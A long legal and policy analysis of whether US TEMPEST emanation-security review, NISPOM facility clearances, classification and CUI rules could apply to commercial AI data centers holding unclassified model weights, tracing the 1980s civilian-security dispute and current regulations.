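# Legal Routes to TEMPEST Review of Commercial AI Data Centers Holding Unclassified Model Weights

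## What a TEMPEST review is and why it stops at classified information

TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of compromising emanations, which are unintended signals from electronic equipment that reveal the information it processes. The signals can travel as radio waves, as currents along a cable or as sound. In a TEMPEST review, a government specialist assesses how exposed a facility is to such eavesdropping. The review ends with either required countermeasures or a finding that the facility needs none. Federal agencies review their own sites this way, as well as those of contractors who do classified work for them.

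Commercial AI data centers normally fall outside the TEMPEST review system. A spy would want a data center's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. But the TEMPEST rules apply only to classified information and a defined set of government systems, and weights are unclassified unless a government official has classified them, however closely the company guards them. This limit comes mostly from a dispute over who should control civilian computer security, which Congress and the White House settled between 1987 and 1990. It has little to do with physics or with how much damage a theft would do.

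### Leakage and its remedies

The usual example is an old computer monitor. A cathode ray tube draws its picture line by line, and the electronics that control the brightness of each point also act as a weak radio transmitter. Someone with a directional antenna and a receiver tuned to the display's sweep frequency can reconstruct the picture from up to a kilometer away, according to IEEE's introductory page *Tempest / Data Security*. The eavesdropper doesn't need a software flaw and leaves no trace. Flat panels and fast digital circuits also leak signals, at other frequencies, and researchers have picked up signals from AI chips in the laboratory. The one-kilometer range is for cathode ray tubes and can't be assumed to apply to a data center.

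IEEE groups the remedies into shielding, filtering and distance. A metal enclosure weakens the fields that get out. Filters on power lines and data cables stop the signal from leaving by wire. The power of a radiated signal falls with the square of the distance, so an eavesdropper kept twice as far away receives a quarter as much.

Distance is also the cheapest remedy for anyone who already controls the land, so reviewers care a lot about inspectable space, the area around equipment where an eavesdropper would stand out or guards could remove him. If the signal is too weak to be useful by the edge of that area, no other remedy is needed.

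### How a review runs

The current instruction for facilities is CNSSI 7000, issued in May 2004 by the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that writes security rules for the government's most sensitive systems. It is classified Confidential. The committee, then called NSTISSC, issued the instruction's predecessor, *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (NSTISSI 7000), in 1993. That version is public with heavy redactions, and several agencies have published unclassified orders for carrying it out. As a result, outsiders know the procedure fairly well but know very little about the thresholds.

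The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* lays out the civilian version. An FAA security office first identifies the agency and contractor facilities that process information within the order's scope. It then selects those that meet the classified criteria for a review and sends their names to the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA), the government specialist who conducts the review or validates one done by someone else. The FAA's CTTA sat in the office of the Secretary of Transportation, one level above the agency.

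The CTTA has to weigh at least six factors, which NSTISSC listed in an annex:

- location, including how close the site is to the establishments of countries that could mount a technical attack
- the volume of information at each level from unclassified to Top Secret, which the reviewer counts in pages, messages or screens
- how sensitive that information is, as a guide to whether an adversary would bother
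- perishability, meaning whether the information keeps its value for years or for days
- physical control, down to the guards' hours, the cleaners and vending staff, and who may park next to the building
- the emanation profile of the equipment, from existing tests if there are any

The CTTA also determines the size of the inspectable space. If emanations could escape it, the CTTA recommends the most cost-effective way to contain them and records the estimated cost. An official appointed by the head of the department or agency then decides on the recommendation. NSTISSC states that a requirement for a review does not imply a need for countermeasures, and a site with a wide perimeter and little threat nearby may well need none.

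The Air Force adds steps before and after the review. *Emission Security* (2007) requires a unit to contact its base security office before it chooses a room, starts architectural design or buys equipment. The office first does a desktop analysis of whether the threat justifies a review. If it does, the office carries out the review and the CTTA validates it, a step the Air Force explains by the cost of some countermeasures. The unit installs the required countermeasures, the office inspects and certifies the result, and a reassessment follows every three years. A temporary waiver lasts one year, and the unit can renew it twice. Only a CTTA can waive a countermeasure permanently, and disproportionate cost is one of the accepted grounds.

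Most of the countermeasures are more ordinary than a shielded vault. The Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) devotes much of its catalog to separation. Equipment and wiring that carry unencrypted classified information (called RED) must stay a set distance from equipment and wiring that do not (BLACK), and from pipes and other stray metal that could conduct a signal out of the room. The manual also lists filters, shielded cables, shielded enclosures and specially certified equipment.

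An assessor could apply nearly all of this to a commercial AI site. The question of how long information will keep its value applies to model weights as well as to war plans, and the annex already has a column for unclassified material. Staffing the review would be harder. A CTTA must be a US government employee appointed by a department or agency, with three continuous years of technical experience in the field, so a lab cannot hire one. A lab's uncleared engineers also cannot read the threat criteria, which the FAA left out of its own order because they are classified. A company can pay a private firm to measure its emissions, and that might be worth the money, but it would not be a TEMPEST review, and no agency head with the authority to act on the findings would back it.

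### What sets a review in motion

The general rule for federal agencies is 32 CFR 2001.51, *Technical security*. It requires agency heads to determine which technical countermeasures, including TEMPEST, are "necessary to detect or deter exploitation of classified information through technical collection methods". They "may apply" countermeasures in accordance with NSTISSI 7000. Agency heads must therefore make a decision, but they can decide that no countermeasures are necessary, even for classified information. The surrounding rules, in eCFR's *Subpart E—Safeguarding* as amended to July 2026, also concern classified information. They require agencies to protect it "regardless of its form" and let agency heads adopt alternative measures on risk-management grounds. They contain no parallel duty for unclassified information.

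The regulation rests on two national policy documents, CNSSI 7000 and the broader CNSSP 300, the *National Policy on Control of Compromising Emanations*, which dates from April 2004. Pentagon inspectors still use both. Under their June 2026 checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), they must determine whether a site needs countermeasures "based on the geographical location and classification level processed". The checklist applies TEMPEST considerations to every location outside the continental United States and to "select" locations inside it. A contractor with a classified contract in Ohio may therefore never deal with a CTTA.

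The 1993 text is the best public evidence of what triggers a review under CNSSI 7000. In it, NSTISSC required a review of certain facilities "where national security information is processed", to choose countermeasures for national security systems. Statute defines a national security system as a federal information system that handles classified, intelligence or certain military functions. The companion installation guide, *NSTISSAM TEMPEST2/95* (1995), has the same scope. The paragraph on sites within the United States is mostly blacked out, but the surviving words "will not", followed by an entry for Top Secret information, suggest that these sites are not reviewed by default, with listed exceptions.

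CNSSP 300 also depends in practice on whether classified information will be processed. The Air Force implements the policy through the 2007 instruction, under which the process begins when a unit intends to process classified information. The Naval Sea Systems Command's *Installation Criteria for Shipboard Secure Electrical Information Processing Systems* (1993) described the national policy then in force in similar terms, as covering equipment "used to process classified" information.

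TEMPEST rules sometimes cover unclassified information. In countries that NSTISSC rated as high-threat environments, reviewers were to look at equipment handling anything from unclassified to Top Secret information. The FAA order covers "sensitive unclassified national security information" as well as classified. The Air Force includes unclassified but sensitive information "in some instances", which it lists in a Secret manual. The government evidently worries about emanations from unclassified systems when it thinks the threat is serious enough.

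These exceptions occasionally let unclassified information qualify, but a site must also pass a test about whose system it is. The 1993 instruction binds federal departments and agencies "and their agents", which includes contractors, consultants and licensees. An AI lab or other private company that keeps its own information on machines it runs for itself fails that test, even if the data center is in a high-threat country.

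### The civilian catalog

Most information on the civilian side of government is unclassified. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets security standards for those systems, covers electromagnetic leakage in its catalog of controls, SP 800-53. Control PE-19 requires protection against leakage through electromagnetic emanations, and an enhancement, PE-19(1), ties that protection to national policy.

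Rather than apply the whole catalog, agencies start from one of three baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. They then add or remove controls to suit the system. None of the baselines includes PE-19 or its enhancement, which CSF Tools' *PE-19(1): National Emissions Policies and Procedures* marks "Not part of any baseline". An agency could therefore build a system to the high baseline and pass every audit without considering emanations. PE-19 takes effect only when someone selects it. That could be an agency for a particular system, a contracting officer, or the drafters of a voluntary standard, such as the one now being prepared for SL5 (Security Level 5, protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states).

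Selecting PE-19(1) might not achieve much. The enhancement calls for protection under national emissions security policies "based on the security category or classification of the information". Those policies depend on whether information is classified, even though security categories also cover unclassified systems. A lab that adopted the enhancement would therefore be referred to a Confidential document that contains little relevant to its case.

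### How Washington drew the line

The government once tried to extend protection beyond classified information. On September 17, 1984, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. The directive warned that pieces of unclassified information, each harmless alone, could reveal secrets in aggregate. Agencies had to secure systems holding classified information by whatever means were necessary. They had to protect other sensitive "government or government-derived" information in proportion to the threat and the possible damage. For sensitive information in private hands whose loss could harm national security, the government would "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" the private sector.

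That last provision describes a modern lab's weights well. The directive told a steering group of cabinet officers to identify categories of sensitive non-government information and recommend steps to protect them. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-making and eavesdropping agency, National Manager for the effort, and it counted emission security among the forms of protection. If a company had held valuable weights in 1985, NSA staff could have advised it about emanations but could not have ordered it to do anything.

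NSDD-145 might have spread TEMPEST countermeasures more widely, but the Pentagon had begun to limit them even for classified work because of their cost. In the December 1984 Defense Department memorandum *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry*, the retired general Richard Stilwell complained that spending on TEMPEST at contractors' sites had been rising "dramatically" and often went far beyond national policy. He banned the countermeasures at the Confidential level and demanded "a clear and compelling requirement" before anyone imposed them at Secret. Congress's auditors examined the Pentagon's program in the GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986).

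The fight was over a follow-up policy, *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (Poindexter, 1986), known as NTISSP 2. Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, sent it to agencies on October 29, 1986. It defined sensitive but unclassified information as anything whose disclosure, loss or misuse "could adversely affect national security or other Federal Government interests". The examples ranged from economic and agricultural information to commercial secrets that citizens had given the government. Agency heads would decide what qualified. The policy applied to executive agencies "and entities, including their contractors", that handled such information electronically.

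How far this policy reached into private business is still open to argument. As written, it covered federal agencies and those working for them. But its critics read it alongside NSDD-145 and a Pentagon paper, also from September 1984, which claimed that open databases were saving Soviet military industries years of research. *White House cancels controls on databases* (*Physics Today*, 1987) reported that the policy would have let the NSA and the Pentagon review what went into electronic databases and who could use them. Its examples included the National Library of Medicine's index and the National Science Foundation's supercomputer centers. Scientific societies, library associations, civil liberties groups and information companies all objected. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, called the two directives "an unprecedented expansion of the military's influence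 into our society".

NSA witnesses told Congress that civilian agencies lacked coordination and that the NSA had the expertise to help. The evidence supported the first claim. When the General Accounting Office surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies in 1985, it found all of them vulnerable, and only two offered what it considered adequate training. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), its report on the bill that settled the matter, recounts this testimony at length. The committee accepted that civilian computers were badly protected but would not put the NSA in charge. A government attorney had also told the committee that earlier statutes already gave civilian agencies the job, and that nobody could tell which of the two sets of guidance would prevail if they conflicted.

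The White House gave way before Congress passed the bill. Poindexter had lost his post in the Iran-contra affair, and his successor, Frank Carlucci, rescinded NTISSP 2 on March 16, 1987, after negotiations with the committees. The House passed the bill in June and the Senate in December, and Reagan signed it on January 8, 1988. *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) quotes an information industry representative as saying the industry was "very pleased".

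The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for writing security standards for sensitive information in federal computer systems. It excluded systems holding classified information and a group of military and intelligence systems that an earlier law, the Warner Amendment, had already set apart. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only to the extent that it found them consistent with the needs of sensitive information.

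The act's definitions matter more for AI labs than its division of labor does. Congress defined sensitive information as any unclassified information whose loss or misuse could adversely affect the national interest, the conduct of federal programs or personal privacy, which could easily include model weights. But it defined a federal computer system as one that an agency operates, or that a contractor or other organization uses to process information "on behalf of the Federal Government to accomplish a Federal function". That definition doesn't cover the systems a lab uses to train its own model for its own customers.

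Section 8 bars reading the act to give a federal agency power over how anyone gathers, keeps, discloses, uses or sells "privately-owned information". This rule applies only to this act. It does not stop Congress from granting the power in another law, or a company from accepting obligations in a contract, so opponents of federal security rules for labs who cite section 8 would have only a narrow defense.

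### NSA and NIST since 1990

President Bush completed the settlement on July 5, 1990, with National Security Directive 42, the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). It rescinded NSDD-145, except for protection activities already under way. The NSA's director remained National Manager, but only for national security systems, which are those that the government, its contractors or its agents operate and that hold classified information or serve listed intelligence and military functions. The directive kept emission security in the mission but dropped the promise to help private owners of sensitive information. It also denied the committee and the National Manager any authority to issue policies or run programs for "systems other than national security systems".

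This clause legally limits the scope of CNSSP 300 and CNSSI 7000. CNSS, the committee that wrote them, gets its mandate from the 1990 directive, as it acknowledged in the foreword to its *National Directive On Security of National Security Systems* (2004). The directive gives the committee no power to make rules for commercial data centers, so extending the TEMPEST instruction to them would take more than a decision by the NSA. The definition of a national security system also includes unclassified systems that help command military forces, so "classified information" is a good but incomplete shorthand for the boundary.

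The division still allowed the NSA to assess unclassified systems in limited cases. In a bulletin explaining the new arrangement, NIST (1991) told agencies that the NSA would assess the vulnerabilities of information systems at the request of federal agencies and their contractors. The NSA would give priority to national security systems but would also consider requests for unclassified systems if the inquiry went to NIST first. These assessments produced only recommendations, and companies without a government contract were not listed among those who could request one.

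Today's statutes keep the same structure. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, in section 3552 of title 44, defines a national security system as one used or operated by an agency, its contractor or another organization on the agency's behalf. The system must also either serve certain intelligence or military functions or hold information that an executive order or statute requires to be kept classified. NIST's mandate, in section 278g-3 of title 15, covers the other federal systems. Neither provision covers a system that a private company runs purely for itself, because both apply only to federal systems.

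Officials also cannot close the gap just by classifying the weights. The 2009 executive order on classification lets them classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. The same test that keeps the NSA out of a commercial data center therefore applies to classification: the government must have a connection to the weights, however valuable they are and however skilled the people trying to steal them. A clearance, a contract, a lease or a statute might give the government that connection to a lab's own weights.

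## Facility clearances under the NISPOM

A facility clearance is a government determination that a company may have access to classified information. An AI lab needs one to do classified work for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. A clearance is of limited help in getting TEMPEST review for the lab's own weights, even though TEMPEST rules are part of the wider system that protects classified information. The clearance covers the company, but the physical and technical safeguards cover only the particular rooms and computers that hold classified information, so they don't extend to a commercial data hall that holds only unclassified weights.

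The rules for facility clearances are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, 32 CFR Part 117, which binds companies that receive classified information or produce it for the government. The Pentagon first issued the NISPOM as a manual in 1995 and made it a regulation in December 2020.

### Getting cleared

A lab cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or a cleared company must sponsor it, and the lab must need classified information to meet a "legitimate" government requirement. Wanting expert help with its own security does not qualify. An agency could perhaps create a qualifying need by signing an agreement to give the lab classified threat reports, since the rule covers agreements and joint research as well as purchases. A limited clearance is also available for a single, narrowly defined contract or circumstance, but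 the agency would have to describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk.

The sponsor sends its request to one of the five cognizant security agencies that run the program: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most companies deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the program for the Defense Department and, as of 2020, for 33 other agencies. DCSA oversaw about 12,500 cleared headquarters, divisions and branch offices that year, according to the preamble in the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

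To qualify, the lab must be organized under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. It must also name a senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, a security officer, and an official in charge of insider threats. One person can hold more than one of these jobs. Everyone in these jobs must normally be a US citizen and has to pass a personal investigation at the level of the company's clearance.

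The security agency then looks at everyone else who can influence the company, including major shareholders and directors. It can require them to get clearances too, or let the board exclude them by formal resolution. A lab could keep a foreign co-founder in the business, for example, if the board certified that he would have no access to classified information and couldn't adversely affect how the company performs its classified contracts.

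Foreign money causes more trouble. Every applicant fills in a form about foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The security agency considers a company to be under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The power can come from shares, contracts or a say in who sits on the board. An applicant under FOCI gets no access until it has put acceptable safeguards in place. For loans and foreign revenue, these can include rewriting a contract, finding other customers or separating the division that does the classified work. For shareholdings, the usual instruments are:

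- a board resolution, when the foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat
- a security control agreement, when the shareholder has a right to a seat but doesn't control the company, which adds at least one cleared outside director
- a special security agreement, when the foreign owner does control the company, which leaves it a minority voice on the board and generally requires a further government finding before the company sees Top Secret or other especially sensitive information
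- a proxy agreement or voting trust, under which cleared US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares and the company's access has no special limits

All but the first also require a permanent security committee of the board, annual reports to the government and a plan to control what foreign employees and visitors can access. For a lab with overseas investors and many foreign researchers, these requirements are probably the hardest part of getting cleared. Under the rule, the government may also impose "any security method, safeguard, or restriction" it believes necessary in FOCI cases. That could in principle include shielding a room, but only to protect classified information or the performance of classified contracts.

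### From the company to the room

Once the lab has a clearance, the contract determines most of what it must do. The contracting office attaches a security specification, which for Pentagon contracts is DD Form 254. Department of Defense instructions describe the completed form as the principal authorized means of giving a contractor classification guidance and security requirements. The form identifies the information that needs protection and the guides the contractor must follow. The contracting office can add physical or technical requirements beyond those in the NISPOM and can put them elsewhere in the contract, so a lab's lawyers should read the whole contract.

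The Department of Defense's *DD Form 254* (1999) included a box reading "Have TEMPEST requirements" in its list of things a contractor might have to do. A contracting officer who ticked the box made TEMPEST requirements part of that contract.

A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises. In 2017 only 3,658 of more than 12,000 cleared facilities had this approval. Under the Department of Defense's *A Guide for the Preparation of a DD Form 254* (2011), officials were to enter "None" as the required level of safeguarding when a contractor would store nothing classified at its own facility. A lab could hold a Top Secret clearance on those terms without changing the physical security of its data center.

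Classified computer systems need a separate approval. Under section 117.18, the lab appoints a cleared manager for them, rates the harm a breach of each one would do, selects and installs controls, tests them and certifies the result. The security agency must then authorize each system before anyone processes classified information on it, and the lab monitors it afterward. The baseline is "moderate-confidentiality, low-integrity, and low-availability" unless the contract imposes something else.

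That default is separate from the moderate baseline in NIST's civilian catalog, which leaves out PE-19, the control on electromagnetic leakage. The security agencies write their own guidance for classified systems, drawing on NIST's catalog and on a CNSS instruction for national security systems. An agency could therefore include PE-19 in its guidance, or a contract could require it, so a contractor may have to consider emanations even at the default rating.

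Moderate confidentiality is also an odd default for model weights. It provides only middling protection against disclosure, when the whole concern is that a foreign intelligence service might copy a file worth billions of dollars. An agency worried about that threat would have to require a higher level in the contract.

### Time and money

The rule sets no deadline for a clearance decision. Contracting offices are supposed to allow enough lead time, and the security agency can grant an interim clearance while the investigations continue. The provisions on subcontractors suggest that delays are common. If a clearance comes too late for the subcontract that prompted it, the agency keeps processing the application as long as the company didn't cause the delay, further classified negotiations may follow within 12 months, and the company has a reasonable chance of winning such work. For a lab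 with a complicated shareholder list, the timing will probably depend more on the FOCI negotiations than on the paperwork.

The government pays to process the facility clearance and to investigate the employees who need access. The company pays for its security program, at least initially. The Department of Defense's cost figures come from a survey for fiscal year 2017. The office that oversees the industrial security program suspended the survey after that year until it had a new method. Today's costs are presumably higher.

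In that survey, 1,038 facilities with approved storage reported what they spent on protecting classified information, most of it on security staff and guards. The department estimated a total of about $1.41 billion for all 3,658 such facilities, or roughly $386,000 each, but the largest facilities averaged about $4.8 million. Companies too big to count as small businesses averaged $864,662 per facility, or $432,312 excluding the largest facilities.

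Even the top figure is small for a lab that spends billions on computing. Restructuring a board, keeping foreign researchers out of some projects, and running a separate set of machines that most of the staff can't use are larger burdens, but they are harder to put in dollars. The survey is also of little use for estimating the price of a TEMPEST review, since it covered the ordinary running of a security program and gave no separate figure for shielding.

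### The TEMPEST section that disappeared

The NISPOM used to include rules on TEMPEST, which took up the first page of Chapter 11 in the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (1995, with changes up to 2001). The rules defined compromising emanations as signals that would disclose classified information, so they did not cover unclassified model weights. For classified information, they set out clearly who could impose countermeasures and who would pay for them.

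Contractors were to apply countermeasures "only in proportion to the threat of exploitation and the resulting damage". The contracting office had to identify the countermeasures in writing and, for sites within the United States, get the security agency's approval before imposing them. A prime contractor couldn't pass TEMPEST requirements on to a subcontractor unless both government offices agreed. The government carried out the threat and vulnerability studies, and the contractor only had to report what kinds of classified information it would process, where, and whom to call.

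The contractor could charge all countermeasure costs directly to the contract. If the information needed shielding or shielded equipment, which the manual called "extreme countermeasures", the government was supposed to supply them. Most of this follows the reasoning in General Stilwell's 1984 memorandum.

The current regulation has no equivalent. TEMPEST does not appear in its acronym list or definitions, and its sections on safeguarding and information systems have no provision for emanations. The Pentagon did not mention TEMPEST when it listed the specific changes it was making in 2020.

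Cleared companies can still face TEMPEST requirements. The contracting office can write them into a contract as additional technical requirements, and 32 CFR 2001.51 still requires the agency to consider technical countermeasures for classified information. The Pentagon also has a procurement clause on emanations. Contracts involving intelligence information are subject to the intelligence agencies' own directives, including the one for SCIFs, the specially accredited rooms for the most tightly held intelligence.

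Contractors have lost the 1995 manual's protections against unnecessary requirements. The current NISPOM does not require a second government office to approve TEMPEST countermeasures in advance, and it no longer guarantees that the contractor can recover their cost. Payment now depends on the contract. Under the standard security clause in federal contracts, a company can seek a price adjustment if the government changes the security requirements after signing and the change raises its costs. The lab has to include the cost of the original requirements in its bid. A lab negotiating a classified contract today would do well to ask for the 1995 terms in writing.

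### What happens to weights that stay behind

OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory is a test of how far the facility clearance rules reach. In 2025 the company supplied a model to Los Alamos, an Energy Department nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, for use on a classified network, while the original weights stayed in commercial hands.

The copy enters the classified system when it arrives. It runs on machines that process classified questions and answers, so the government must protect those machines, and a reviewer could assess their emanations. Company employees who work inside a government facility follow the host's security procedures. If they might see nuclear weapons data, they must also be granted access under the Energy Department's rules. But these safeguards all concern the laboratory, its network and the people allowed near it.

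The weights in the commercial hall contain no classified information, and sending a copy to a classified computer doesn't change that. The hall still needs no storage approval or system authorization, and a CTTA, the government's TEMPEST specialist, has no reason to visit. If the two copies are identical, a spy could target either one, and protecting the copy in New Mexico doesn't make the commercial copy harder to steal.

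The result would be different if scientists at Los Alamos trained the model further on classified documents and the company wanted to move the new weights to its own data center. Under the NISPOM, a contractor that incorporates classified information into new material, or generates it "in new form", must carry the classification forward. Models can memorize parts of their training data, so officials would have good reason to treat the new weights as classified. The data center would then need approved storage and an authorized system, and the contracting office could require a TEMPEST review. This is the most direct way for a facility clearance to lead to TEMPEST review of a commercial data center, but the company can easily avoid it by leaving the retrained model at Los Alamos.

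A clearance still has some effects outside the classified rooms. During a security review, government inspectors may examine "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor". The company must report suspected espionage at any of its locations to the FBI, including attempts to steal unclassified weights. Its senior manager must also take account of classified threat reporting, so at least one executive may learn who is trying to get in and how. This knowledge could help a lab more than any single countermeasure, although the executive couldn't share the details with uncleared engineers. But these provisions cover only inspection, reporting and warning, so an inspector who objected to the location of the commercial servers couldn't use the NISPOM to make the company move them. The rule even leaves controlled unclassified information (CUI), the government's main category of protected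 unclassified information, to other regulations.

### Shared buildings

Section 117.2(a)(4) applies the NISPOM to some contracts that don't require anyone to know classified information, but only where classified information is present and "reasonable physical security measures cannot be employed to prevent aural or visual access" to it. It covers people such as a maintenance worker in a classified workshop who has no need to read the plans on the wall but can't practicably be kept from seeing them.

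An AI company could come under this provision if it shared a data center with a government tenant. Its technicians would need clearances if they might see classified screens or overhear classified conversations and no partition or schedule could prevent it. An advocate of wider review might also argue that the two tenants' equipment can't be separated either, because signals travel along shared power lines and pipes.

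The text doesn't support that second step. The provision covers what people can hear or see, and picking up a server's emissions with a radio receiver is neither hearing nor seeing in any ordinary sense. It also requires the presence of classified information and a contract or similar agreement with the government, and it no longer applies if a wall solves the problem. Even where it applies, it protects the government's information from the lab's employees and does not protect the lab's weights.

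A CTTA could still come to the site if the lab shared a building with a classified room. Reviewers consider nearby equipment and wiring that could carry a signal out of the room, so they might ask for some of the lab's racks to be moved or for filters on a shared power supply. The lab would have the inconvenience of a TEMPEST review, but the reviewers would not assess its own leakage. Some of the measures might also protect the weights, but no one would have designed or tested them for that.

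### Could the weights themselves be classified?

These limits would matter less if the weights were classified. The main legal basis for classification is Executive Order 13526, and there is a reasonable case that some weights meet its test of harm. Information qualifies as Secret if its disclosure could be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and officials might well expect such damage from the disclosure of a model that could help an adversary find flaws in American military networks. The order also allows classification of scientific and technological matters related to national security.

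The order's other test, that the government own or control the information, is harder to meet. An agency could meet it by paying a lab to train a model or by buying the weights outright. The power to stop a company from exporting its weights isn't enough, because the order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. A lab's weights didn't originate with an agency, and the power to restrict exports doesn't give the government general authority over who may see the weights within the United States.

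Under the NISPOM, a cleared company that thinks something it developed on its own should be classified must protect the material as though it were classified, mark it as awaiting a decision and send it to an interested agency. To be eligible for classification, the material must incorporate classified information that the company had already received and meet the ownership or control test. A lab could use this procedure to force a decision about its weights, but the answer should be no for a model trained without government data.

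Even classification might not lead to TEMPEST countermeasures, because it doesn't oblige an agency to require them. The lab would still have to keep every uncleared engineer away from its main product, which is a heavy burden to accept for a review that could find the building needs no changes.

Nuclear information falls under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a category called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The ownership test in the executive order doesn't apply to Restricted Data. The NISPOM notes that the Energy Department may classify Restricted Data that private parties generate, so this is a rare case in which officials can classify information that a company produced with its own money and machines.

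Model weights could arguably count as Restricted Data, because a capable model might assemble weapon design information from scattered public sources and give it to anyone who asks. People with access to Restricted Data must already submit material that may contain it for review, even if the potential Restricted Data comes from open literature. An employee whom the Energy Department had cleared for work at Los Alamos might therefore have to report what the commercial version of the model could produce.

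There are good reasons to doubt that the department would classify the whole model. Very little of what a general model has learned concerns nuclear weapons, and the department could deal with the dangerous part by classifying particular outputs and pressing the lab to remove the capability. Classifying the weights would make it hard to offer the model to the public, because the NISPOM defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, and every user might have that. Restricted Data also has no automatic declassification date. This route has legal force over private information, but it would not cover a model without useful nuclear knowledge, even though such a model could be just as valuable to a foreign government.

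The government can also use patent law to keep private technology secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defense agency decides that disclosure would harm national security. The owner can claim compensation, but the government doesn't need to own any part of the invention, so the statute seems well suited to a lab's technology.

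But a secrecy order applies to inventions described in patent applications. A lab might apply to patent a training method or a chip design, but it has no reason to include its weights in an application, and it can keep the method as a trade secret if it fears an order. An order also only restricts disclosure, and doesn't classify the hall where the lab uses the invention or provide for measuring the signals the hall emits.

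## Controlled unclassified information rules and CMMC

Most model weights are not controlled unclassified information (CUI), the government's category for unclassified information that still needs protection. Like classification, the category depends on a connection to the government, and a lab's own weights usually have none. When weights do qualify, the standard safeguards cover passwords, networks, locks and visitors, but not compromising emanations. An agency that wanted a TEMPEST review of a site holding CUI would normally need either the lab's agreement or a legal basis for treating the lab's machines as the government's own.

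### The legal definition

The National Archives issued the executive branch's rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) in 2016, as 32 CFR Part 2002. Under eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), information qualifies only if it meets two conditions. The government, or someone acting for it, must have created the information or possess it. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or specifically permit an agency to control how people handle it. An agency head's general authority to manage risk isn't enough, so an official can't designate a file as CUI just because a foreign government would want it. Agencies may use only the categories that the Archives has approved and published in the online CUI Registry.

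The definition excludes information that a private body "possesses and maintains in its own systems" and that has no government origin or purpose. As worded, the exclusion covers information that "did not come from" an agency "or" that nobody created or held for one. Read literally, the "or" would exclude even a report that a contractor writes for an agency, since the report came from the contractor. That would contradict the definition's opening words, so the sensible reading is that both conditions must hold. The Government Contractor (2024), a legal periodical, recommends starting from what CUI is not, because the definition is so broad.

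### Which weights qualify

Weights that a lab trains with its own money, on data that didn't come from the government, are not CUI, even if the lab later sells the Pentagon access to the model. If the lab gives an agency a copy, that copy may well be CUI, because federal law restricts what officials can do with a company's trade secrets and the Registry has a category for proprietary business information. The lab's own copy would still not be CUI, because it didn't come from the government. As with the model at Los Alamos, two identical files would have different legal status depending on who held them.

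Export controls don't make privately developed weights CUI. The CUI Registry has a category for export-controlled information, but it applies only to information that has the required connection to the government. A lab that keeps export-controlled weights it developed for itself therefore has to follow the export rules but not the CUI rules. Compliance guides can give the opposite impression. For example, ComplianceForge, a vendor of compliance documents, has a chart on which information under the export regulations "may be categorized as" CUI.

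Weights trained under a government contract are the most likely to qualify. If the Pentagon pays a lab to build a model for it, the lab creates the weights for the government, so they qualify if they fit a category of controlled unclassified information. For defense work, the best candidate is controlled technical information, which is technical information that has a military or space application and whose distribution the Pentagon restricts. The weights of a model trained to interpret radar returns would probably count, but those of a general assistant that the Pentagon bought for drafting memos probably wouldn't.

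Mixed funding makes this harder. A lab might do part of its training under a government contract and then use the result in a model it sells commercially. The agency could argue that the lab created the weights for the government, and the lab could answer that the weights are its own product and the government only helped pay for them. Part 2002 has no test for dividing a jointly funded file, so the parties would do well to settle the question in the contract.

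The most disputed case is a private model that a lab fine-tunes, or trains further, on CUI it has received from an agency. Part 2002 regulates the "re-use" of CUI, which means "incorporating, restating, or paraphrasing" it in a new document. The definition of a document is very broad and includes data compilations "from which information can be obtained". A model that reproduces its training records when given the right prompt fits these definitions fairly well.

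The lab can reasonably reply that training adjusts billions of numbers slightly and that most individual records leave no recoverable trace. The definition of a document also covers only material "over which an agency has authority", and the dispute is over whether an agency has authority over the weights. The rule doesn't mention trained models. The lab could show that it tried and failed to extract the original records from the model, but this would be weak evidence because someone else might succeed with a better method. A cautious official would probably treat the weights as CUI, which seems right for a model trained on sensitive records.

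The lab can limit what becomes CUI by putting the fine-tuning into a small add-on file, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. The adapter might then be CUI while the commercial model stays outside the rules. The lab would probably have to keep the adapter separate from the commercial model anyway, because agencies share CUI for a "lawful Government purpose", and improving a product for other customers is unlikely to be one.

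Officials may not give clear answers about CUI status. Contractors have complained that the Pentagon marks even ordinary CUI inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), and model weights are much less familiar material than engineering drawings. Each agency must have a process for challenging CUI status. A lab should ask for a decision before it starts training, because it can't easily remove the data from the weights afterward.

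### Whose system is it?

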